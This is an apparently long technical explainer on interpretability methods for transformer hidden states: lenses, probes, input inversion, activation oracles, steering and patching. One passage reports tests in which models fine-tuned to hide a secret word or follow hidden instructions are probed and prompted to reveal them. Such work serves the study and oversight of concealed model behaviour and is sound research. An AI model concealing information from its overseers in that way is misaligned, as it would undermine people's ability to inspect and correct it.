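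A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post about the largest GPT-2 model. The early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right type, and the guesses often came close to the final prediction long before the last layer. For the words "model with 175", from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the top guess was at first "million" and later a comma. (The correct word was "billion".)

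The method would fail if each layer began by rotating the vector. The rotation would lose no information, but it would make the product with $W_U$ meaningless. The post suggests two reasons why this doesn't happen in GPT-2: layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

The lens works badly in some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports implausible readings from GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

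One of their two explanations is that the later layers' additions may not average out to zero. If the last layer of the toy model added (1, −1) on every text, the lens would be biased towards "dog" on every text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by comparing the average probability that the lens and the model give each token. In GPT-Neo 2.7B the difference was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the difference between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits.

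The other explanation is that layers may represent the same information along different directions. In Pythia 12B, the pattern of which directions vary together changed steadily with depth. A matrix that works for the last layer can therefore give wrong results on an early one.

### The tuned lens (2023)

Belrose and colleagues corrected for both problems by training a matrix $A_k$ and a vector $b_k$ for each layer:

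$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_k(x^k) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_k x^k + b_k)$$

The vector $b_k$ approximates the average of what the later layers add, and the matrix $A_k$ maps the directions used at layer $k$ to those used at the final layer. Training starts with $A_k$ as the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state unchanged. It then adjusts $A_k$ and $b_k$, but not the model, to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, each matrix would have 16.8 million entries.

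On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and with much less bias. A tuned lens trained on a base model also worked well on fine-tuned versions of that model.

The weakness of the tuned lens comes from training it to match the model's final output, which rewards guessing that output early, whether or not the model has reached it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) saw this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On a question where the model had to go from the intermediate step "Mars" to the answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. The logit lens gave uninterpretable fragments up to 58%, then "Mars" and "red".

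They also found that in roughly the first third of the layers, $A_k$ hardly differed from the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Almost all of the tuned lens's advantage there came from $b_k$, which is the same for every text. So better predictions in those layers are not evidence about the particular hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues judged the older logit lens more useful than the tuned lens for inspecting a model's intermediate steps, mainly in later layers.

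### The Jacobian lens (2026)

Gurnee and colleagues calculate the layer's matrix from the model instead of training it to match the output. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it gives the effect of a small change in each coordinate of a hidden state on each coordinate of the final state. They average it over many positions and texts:

$$J_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^k_t}\right], \quad t' \ge t \qquad\qquad \mathrm{JLens}(x^k) = W_U^\top\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_k x^k)$$

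If the later layers always turned $(a, b)$ into $(b, a)$, $J_k$ would be the matrix that swaps the two coordinates, and the lens would read the state correctly. The logit lens, which uses no such matrix, would read each coordinate as the other. The average includes effects on later positions ($t' > t$), so the lens can also show words that the model might use later. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations behind these words "verbalizable".

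Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues checked such readings on six sets of prompts for which they knew what unstated concept the model should work out along the way. The Jacobian lens ranked that concept near the top more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets, but it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

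A second test changes the hidden state. Each token has a direction in the stream, and the researchers swap the state's components along two of these directions and leave the rest unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6". On 50 two-step questions like this, the swap produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

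In a broader test with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded when the swap was applied at double strength. Swaps of number words had a low success rate. Swaps failed more often when the original concept had been weak in the lens, so a strong reading is more trustworthy than a weak one.

The lens also captures only a small part of the hidden state. About 25 token directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states. The output is a list of single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear with no indication of how they are related. Readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense either.

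A hidden state can also contain information that the lens does not show as a word. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of equal width, it broke its lines in the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked it for the width of a line in the same passage, numbers appeared at twenty positions.

The lens can also show a concept that only some of the model's outputs depend on. "Spanish" appeared in the lens whenever the model read a Spanish passage, but swapping it for "French" changed only some of the model's answers. After the swap, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the text.

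Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, introduces the work with an analogy to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and control. The lens readings don't depend on that analogy. Anthropic's researchers obtained them from the company's own closed models, though they released their code and put a version for open models online.

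### Linear probes

Lenses can only return tokens. A linear probe is a classifier trained on hidden states to detect a property that the researcher chooses, such as whether a film review is positive:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x^k + b)$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. With $w$ = (2, −1) and $b$ = 0, a state of (2, 1) scores 3 and gets a probability of 0.95, while (1, 2) scores 0 and gets 0.5.

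A probe's accuracy has to be measured on texts outside its training set. A probe for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights and an offset, enough to fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 hidden states. The accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. If 70% of the reviews are positive, a probe with 70% accuracy may just be labeling every review positive.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Li and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a model on biographies of fictional people and then gave it prompts containing only a person's name. Probing for the biographical facts is difficult here because they are in the model's weights and not in the text. On one dataset of this kind, linear probes reached 25% accuracy, which would be chance level with four equally common answers but five times chance with twenty.

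The model's own answers are another useful baseline. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the dataset, and the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of the open-ended questions correctly. On yes/no versions of the same questions, their accuracy fell to near chance, so the facts may not be stored in a form that any probe could read reliably.

Gurnee and colleagues built a simpler probe that needs no training. They averaged the hidden states from prompts that all implied the same unstated concept, such as China, and subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the resulting direction into a part made up of Jacobian-lens words and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's changed the answer to match that concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%. A probe can therefore detect a concept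 mostly through the part of the state that has less effect on the answer.

Probes take little compute to train, but each one tests only for a single property that a researcher chose in advance. Even if a probe predicts that property accurately, this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### Recovering the input text

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different texts almost never give a decoder the same hidden state, even if one looks only at the last token. Their theorem has these conditions:

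- The vocabulary and the maximum text length are finite, and every layer has at least one attention head.
- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. GELU meets this condition, but ReLU does not because it has a corner at zero.
- The starting weights are random draws from a continuous distribution, such as a normal one.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

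Under these conditions, the probability that any two texts share a final last-token state is zero.

In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two texts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. They rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two texts different states. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both texts the same state. This remains true after training, because gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume.

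Someone could still build a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Rounding also causes collisions, because the theorem assumes exact numbers. A state with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can take $2^{65,536}$ values. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so there are more possible texts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and some of those texts must share a state. The theorem also assumes gradient descent, while most developers of large models train with Adam, a more complicated method. With these limits on the proof, the experiments matter as much as the proof does.

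Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted two states as identical if they were less than $10^{-6}$ apart. They found no identical pairs in any model or layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

A stricter test took the ten texts with the closest states and extended each with every vocabulary token in turn, producing a reported 343 billion-plus pairs per model. GPT-2 small and Gemma 3 1B still had no collisions. Compressing several models' weights to 4 or 8 bits didn't cause any either.

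The SipIt algorithm reconstructs the input text from the model's weights and one layer's hidden states at every position. The state at position 1 depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. In the worst case it tries the whole vocabulary at every position, but gradients help it find good candidates early.

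SipIt recovered every token of 100 texts from GPT-2 small's hidden states. Each text had 20 tokens, and recovering one took 28 seconds on average. Trying candidate tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. Ten of the texts were random tokens, so the method doesn't rely on the text making sense. For 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B, SipIt recovered all 50 ten-token texts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

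In principle, the last token's hidden state is enough to recover the whole text, but Nikolaou and colleagues left finding an efficient method to future work. Anyone who stores a full set of hidden states is still, in effect, storing the user's text.

SipIt also makes it possible to compute neuron activations in the layers before a saved hidden state, whereas running the model forward from that state gives only those in later layers. If `hidden_states[10]` covers every position, SipIt can recover the text from it, and running the model on that text gives the neuron activations in the first ten layers too.

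These results can hold even though normalisation and other steps are many-to-one. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that a transformer is not invertible on arbitrary input vectors, since many of them can lead to the same output, but it can still be invertible on the much smaller set of inputs that come from real tokens.

A hidden state can determine the whole input without showing any computation. The embeddings in `hidden_states[0]` already determine the text, before any attention head or MLP has run. Similarly, the text "17 × 24 =" determines the answer, 408, without stating it. If a linear probe could read 408 from layer 20 but not from layer 2, that would show that the model had done some computation between those layers, which recovering the text from both layers would not show.

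Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails, the reason can't be that the information is missing. This holds for anything that follows from the input, but it also means that a probe can succeed at finding something the model may not have computed. If the input is a multiplication problem whose answer is 408, a sufficiently powerful classifier could reconstruct the text from a layer's hidden state, do the multiplication itself and report 408, even if the model hadn't computed the product at that layer. This is a good reason to keep probes simple.

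### Descriptions in words

The same problem can affect a newer method, in which a second language model describes the hidden state. Karvonen and colleagues trained these describing models, called activation oracles, by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to study. A user gives the oracle one or more hidden states and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and the oracle answers in ordinary language.

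The question contains a placeholder token for each hidden state. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the hidden state $v$ to the oracle's own residual stream $h$ at that token:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The rescaling makes $v$ as long as $h$, so states from different layers have similar lengths when they reach the oracle. It also erases the original length of $v$, so two states that point the same way but differ in length give the oracle the same input.

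The oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and requests for up to 20 tokens just before or after the tokens whose states the oracle received. The last kind needs no human labels. Training took ten hours on one high-end GPU for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B.

Li and colleagues pointed out that an oracle might recover the input text and answer from that. Their test with the fictional people guards against this, because the text contains only a name. The earlier oracles they tested did not do significantly better than chance. Karvonen and colleagues used their own version of the test. Their open models got about 14% of answers right, against about 5% without oracle training, and an oracle made from Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%, so the oracles do read something that is not in the text.

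The oracles did better than earlier methods at uncovering information that models concealed. In one task, each model had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time. The best earlier method that uses the model's internals, based on the logit lens, named it 4% of the time. In another task, the models followed hidden instructions, and the oracle's lead was smaller, 59% to 52%.

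In one of the three tasks with secrets, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle, which had access to the model's internals. The strongest text-only method put words like "The secret is" into the user's message and let the model finish it.

The main weakness is that the oracles often give a definite answer with little to support it, because Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a later test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes a partial remedy, which is to sample several answers and keep an answer only if enough of them agree. This can filter out random guesses, but not a mistake the oracle makes every time.

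An activation oracle can also miss information that a hidden state contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a hidden state represents from what an oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the state lacks it.

Natural-language autoencoders, another recent method, turn a hidden state into text and then check the text by trying to rebuild the state from it alone. A close match between the rebuilt and original states shows that the text carries much of the state's information, but individual statements in it can still be false. Gurnee and colleagues warn that every method that generates free text risks producing descriptions with no basis in the hidden state.

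## Does readable information show what the model used?

Readable information does not by itself show what the model used. A linear probe can read a property from a hidden state even if no later layer uses it. This happens easily in a transformer because whatever a sublayer adds to the residual stream stays there until something removes it. For example, one coordinate of a toy model's state might be 1 for French text and −1 for English text, while every later weight that multiplies this coordinate is zero. A probe would identify the language perfectly, but changing the coordinate would never change the output.

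A probe can also learn the task instead of finding the answer in the hidden state. If the state identifies the current word, a probe for parts of speech can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It will then score well even if the model doesn't represent parts of speech.

Researchers test whether a probe is memorising by training the same probe on meaningless labels. To find out whether the model uses what the probe reads, they have to change the hidden state and let the rest of the model run.

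### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the comparison with meaningless labels. They assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained probes to predict these tags. A probe can do this only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

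Their probes read the first layer of ELMo, a language model built on recurrent networks:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 inner units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 inner units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP does nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The choice of measure can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

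*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that all accuracy on a control task, where the probe predicts random tags, comes from the probe itself. The paper's own probing method scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look unselective, but its other tests suggested the opposite. A hidden state that identifies a word contains what a probe needs to look up that word's random tag, so low selectivity doesn't show that the hidden state lacks the real property.

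Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run would produce the right answer. Copying worked more often for states from early positions, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes scored higher than this control.

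*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden state encodes the property. The model may still not use the property, because selectivity compares two probe accuracies, and neither depends on what the later layers do with the state.

### Detecting a property and changing it

Steering is a direct test of use. It adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs:

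$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model uses what a probe reads, adding the probe's direction should change the output accordingly.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two roles in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They collected last-token hidden states for true and false answers, and for positive and negative reviews, and computed a range of directions for each property:

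$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

The vector $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, the average state of one group minus the average of the other. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how states vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for this variation, while a very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference. To make the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker matched the directions' side effects, measured as the average change in next-word predictions on unrelated sentences.

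The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, adding the best probe's direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as adding the mean difference did. For sentiment, the two directions steered the model about equally well, so how much detection and steering differ depends on the property.

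A two-coordinate example shows how such a gap can arise. Let the state be $(y+n,\ n)$, where $y$ is 1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, and $n$ is unrelated noise. The second coordinate contains nothing about truth, but subtracting it from the first cancels the noise and leaves exactly $y$, so the best probe direction is (1, −1). If later layers read only the first coordinate, the best steering direction is (1, 0), which is also the direction of the mean difference. A step of length 1 along the probe's direction moves the first coordinate by only 0.71.

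The mean difference can fail too. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, but adding the mean difference made the model invent more answers. They also found a direction from the unembedding matrix that detected whether the model would wrap JSON in code-formatting marks and, when added, removed the marks every time. That behaviour is an unusually easy case because it's a choice between two next tokens.

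*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B when it received conflicting instructions. Steering with the direction that best separated the cases worked poorly, scoring 0.156, and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four separate probes worked much better.

Another common test removes the probe's direction from the hidden state and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that removing the direction doesn't remove the information. A new probe, trained on the altered states, recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked.

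Jiang explains this with a state that contains the same value twice, $h = (y, y)$. If the first probe reads the first coordinate, removing its direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. A model that reads the first coordinate will fail, while one that reads the second will be unaffected, even though it also depends on $y$. So the size of the drop in accuracy does not show whether the model needs the information.

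Jiang's alternative removes one probe direction after another until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting all of these directions reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. These were small models on artificial tasks, and a nonlinear copy of the information could survive the deletion. Jiang also warns that the probe and the ablation must act on the same vector. They may not do so in Pythia's last layer, because the library returns that hidden state already normalised.

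### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of the model's internal state with a value from a run on a different text. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" among its other names. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts about landmarks:

1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its hidden states. The model predicts "Paris".
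2. Run it on the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The model predicts "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but replace the hidden state at one layer and one position with the saved one. Let the model finish from there.

To measure the change, let $d$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in each run. A common score is the share of the original difference that the patch restores:

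$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{target}}}{d_{\text{source}} - d_{\text{target}}}$$

With invented values of 4 for the source run, −4 for the target run and 2 for the patched run, the recovery is 6/8, or 75%.

In GPT-2, this code patches `hidden_states[6]` at the last position:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    saved = model(**source, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states

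def patch(module, args):
    x = args[0].clone()
    x[:, -1] = saved[6][:, -1]
    return (x,) + args[1:]

handle = model.transformer.h[6].register_forward_pre_hook(patch)
with torch.no_grad():
    patched_logits = model(**target).logits[:, -1]
handle.remove()
```

Repeating this at every layer shows where the relevant information reaches the last position. Before the first layer, patching the last position has no effect if the prompts have the same number of tokens, because both end in "in". After the last layer, patching it gives exactly the source prompt's prediction, because the next-token logits depend only on that vector. If recovery jumps from 10% to 80% between two layers, most of the information distinguishing the landmarks reached the last position between those layers. Patching the landmark's own position after the last layer can't change the next word.

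Patching one position is more informative than replacing the stream at every position, as Qasim and colleagues did, because replacing it everywhere always transfers the whole answer.

A high recovery shows that the hidden state at this layer and position carries the difference between the prompts, and that later layers can use it. The experiment doesn't identify the neurons or heads involved. In GPT-2 small, `hidden_states[6]` is the sum of 79 vectors (one embedding, 72 head outputs and 6 MLP outputs), and the patch replaces the whole sum. Any later component could have used the patched state. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes between where information starts to affect the output and which weights it comes from.

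Patching also can't detect what the two prompts have in common. Both ask for a location, so the parts of the state that make the model name a city are much the same in each run.

A recovery near zero is harder to interpret, because the state could contain the information while later heads also read "Colosseum" from earlier positions and outweigh the patch. An unchanged output is therefore not enough to support the conclusion in *PatchLens* that the information was somewhere else.

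*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of score and the method of altering the prompt can change which components look important in a patching experiment. It recommends replacing words with similar ones, as in the landmark example, because some other alterations may push the model into states it doesn't normally reach.

### Patching only part of a hidden state

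Researchers often want to know which direction carries the difference, so they replace only the component along one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, showed that this can mislead, because the patch can change the output through a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't use on ordinary text.

Suppose a toy state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but later layers would raise the logit of "Paris" if it were positive. The two states are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the model normally gets its answer in some other way.

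We now patch along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The source state's component along $v$ is 0.71 and the target's is −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 times $v$, which is (1, 1). The target state becomes (0, 1), and the model outputs "Paris" because the second coordinate is now positive. But $v$ combines a first coordinate whose information the model never uses with a second coordinate that can change the output but never varies on real text. The result therefore wrongly suggests that $v$ is the direction that stores the landmark.

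Copying the whole state would reveal the problem, because the result is (1, 0). The second coordinate stays at 0 and the output doesn't change. If patching a direction has a strong effect but patching the full state has almost none, the direction's effect is therefore suspect. Patching a full hidden state is safer because the vector comes from a real run, although its combination with the other positions' states may still be unusual.

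In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They also attributed the practical examples of illusions to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but the toy calculation still holds, so a direction found by searching for a large effect needs a separate check.

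### Is the residual stream linear?

Steering and partial patching seem natural because the residual stream is a sum. John Hewitt, co-author of the control-task paper, argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the sum doesn't justify them. If someone adds $v$ to the state at layer $q$, the state at a later layer $\ell$ is generally neither

$$h^{(\ell)} + v \qquad\text{nor}\qquad h^{(\ell)} + f(v)$$

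for some simple function $f$. The sum still holds, but every term after layer $q$ has changed, because later sublayers read the altered stream through normalisation and nonlinearities. Hewitt adds that one can write the state of a network without residual connections as the same kind of sum, by giving the latest layer a weight of 1 and all earlier layers a weight of 0. Being a sum of layer outputs is therefore not a special property that guarantees predictable steering.

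The toy MLP from histories A to C makes this concrete. Adding $v$ = (1, 0) to its mid-layer state has these effects:

| Mid-layer state | Vector added | Output without it | Output with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | $v$ | (2, 3) | (4, 2) | (2, −1) |
| (1, 2) | $2v$ | (2, 3) | (7, 3) | (5, 0) |
| (0, −1) | $v$ | (1, 0) | (4, 1) | (3, 1) |

Doubling the vector doesn't double the change, and the same vector affects different states differently. The second coordinate falls in the first row and rises in the third.

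Yet adding vectors to hidden states often steers the model as intended. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, he averaged the hidden states for prompts with 15 solved examples, subtracted the average for prompts without examples, and added the result to the hidden states for new prompts. The models then formed past tenses correctly 82–98% of the time and plurals 85–100% of the time. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best layer and strength for each task.

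Controls suggest that the effect depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the hidden state. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), moving the state from one end of a learned direction to the other changed accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. Moving it along random or perpendicular directions changed accuracy by less than 1 point.

Nadaf also found that his vectors could steer a model successfully even when the logit lens could not recover the right answer at any layer. This happened in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model. A small nonlinear probe, checked with a control task, recovered the answer in five of those ten.

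Hewitt accepts that additive changes often work to some extent. He suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that respond well to these changes, and he asks researchers to judge each method by its results. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) goes further and proposes that constraints in the architecture explain why linear methods succeed.

Adding a small enough vector $v$ to the hidden state changes a smooth model's logits by approximately $J_h v$, where $J_h$ is the Jacobian at the current state. This approximation is linear in $v$, but $J_h$ depends on the text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, used it to split a vector's effect on a concept into three factors: how strongly the output responds to the direction, how much room the context leaves for the concept, and whether the change favours the concept's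 words over others.

They measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models. The output was sensitive mainly to about 23 to 47 dimensions, or 0.7–1.2% of the residual stream, and these dimensions varied with the text. A steering vector could promote its concept in one context and suppress it in another. At strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Steering seems to work best when it promotes something the model might have written anyway.

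Shafran and Geva then trained probes restricted to the sensitive dimensions. These steered 17–118% better than ordinary probes, depending on the model, and lost only 3% in detection. This suggests that ordinary probes often find directions that later layers barely respond to.

### Erasure and self-repair

Later layers can also remove what earlier ones wrote. In the sentence about Mary and John, heads 9.6 and 9.9 of GPT-2 small write "Mary" into `hidden_states[10]`. Head 10.7, which lowers predictions of repeated words, then removes part of it in the next layer. A logit-lens reading of `hidden_states[10]` therefore overstates how much of "Mary" will remain.

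Erasure also makes ablations misleading. Suppose one head raises Mary's logit by 3, and a later head responds by lowering it by 2. Switching off the first head also removes the second head's reduction, so the logit falls by only 1, even though the first head added 3. If a third head then becomes more active and adds 1, the logit doesn't fall at all.

Researchers call this self-repair, and it happens in real models. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, Mary's lead over John shrank by only about 5%. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, had made up for much of the missing contribution. McDougall and colleagues later attributed 39% of the self-repair on this task to the loss of suppression. A component may therefore have contributed to the original run even if ablating it has almost no effect.

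### How a model tracks the length of a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic connected readable information to the model's use of it. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku texts with a fixed maximum line width. To break a line in the right place, the model has to estimate how many characters the line already contains, compare that with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters and the line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum." with its space, needs ten more, so the model starts a new line.

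A linear probe on the state after layer 1 predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), even though the model did not represent the count along a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

They tested whether the model uses this curve in two ways. Removing the six dimensions made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" example:

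$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average state for count $c$. Making this change within the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to affect whether the model broke the line.

They then found attention heads that read the curve. To illustrate with a circle, suppose a count of $i$ sits at $i$ degrees and a line width of $k$ at $k$ degrees. If a head rotates the count by 5 degrees, its dot product with the width is largest when $i + 5 = k$, that is, when five characters remain. If the numbers were represented along a single direction, the product would be $i \times k$, which grows with both numbers and has no peak near the end of the line. The model uses several such heads with different offsets, which together give a finer estimate of the remaining space.

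The researchers tested a prediction of this account on ordinary text. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of a new one. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the top prediction.

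The researchers at first made little progress with probing and patching alone, because they were looking for a count along a single direction and didn't know that the model represents the current position separately from the line width. They found the right quantities only after training a second network to express the model's internal states as sums of a few directions from a set of 10 million. How the model combines the widths of several earlier lines is still unknown.

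## Does a single coordinate of a hidden state mean anything?

A single coordinate usually carries slightly more information than a random direction does, and much less than a well-chosen direction. The architecture gives little reason to expect even that small advantage, because in GPT-2 or Llama one can rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and get the same predictions from different coordinates. But training makes a few coordinates grow very large, and gives the rest a weak tendency to respond to the same things in different models.

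### The rotation argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Every component reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix. Heads use their query, key and value matrices, the MLP uses $W_{in}$, and the final prediction uses the unembedding.
2. Every component also writes to the stream through a matrix: the embedding, $W_O$ or $W_{out}$.
3. In between, the stream only adds vectors, and rotating a sum gives the same result as rotating each term and then adding.
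4. The transpose of a rotation matrix $R$ undoes the rotation, so $R^\top R = I$.

Now pick any rotation and change the weights as follows:

$$W_{write} \to R\,W_{write} \qquad\qquad W_{read} \to W_{read}\,R^\top$$

Biases that write to the stream are rotated too. The stream now holds $Rx$ instead of $x$, but each component still computes $W_{read} R^\top R x = W_{read}\,x$, so every attention weight, neuron activation and logit is unchanged.

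In history A of the toy layer, the stream entered at (1, 2), the neuron activations were (1, 1, 0) and the stream left at (2, 3). We can make a rotated copy of the model using the rotation matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). In the copy, the entering state is (−1, 2) and the neurons' input rows are (0.6, 0.8), (−1.4, −0.2) and (1.4, 0.2). The dot products of these rows with the entering state are 1, 1 and −1, so the activations are still (1, 1, 0). The stream leaves at (−1.2, 3.4), which is (2, 3) rotated. The two models do the same thing, but the first coordinate of the entering state is 1 in the original and −1 in the copy.

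Normalisation complicates this symmetry because each of its learned weights multiplies one particular coordinate. In a trained model, one can fold these weights into the next matrix by multiplying each column of $W_{in}$ by that coordinate's weight and setting the weight to 1. RMSNorm then only divides by the root mean square, which depends only on the vector's length, so a rotation doesn't affect it. A matrix that stretched the stream would, which is why the argument needs a rotation and not just any invertible matrix. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, but centring the weights that write to the stream makes the mean zero already. After these changes, the symmetry is exact in both GPT-2 and Llama, up to rounding.

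Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 generally lack this freedom. They multiply each coordinate of a sublayer's normalised output by a learned weight just before adding it to the stream, and no later matrix can absorb those weights.

In every model, MLP neurons differ from residual stream coordinates because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two ReLU neurons have inputs (1, −1) and therefore activations (1, 0). Rotating the inputs with the same $R$ gives (1.4, 0.2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). One can reorder or rescale neurons without changing the model, but one can't mix them. Their axes are therefore a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that the architecture or training treats differently from a random rotation of them. This doesn't establish whether individual neurons are easy to interpret.

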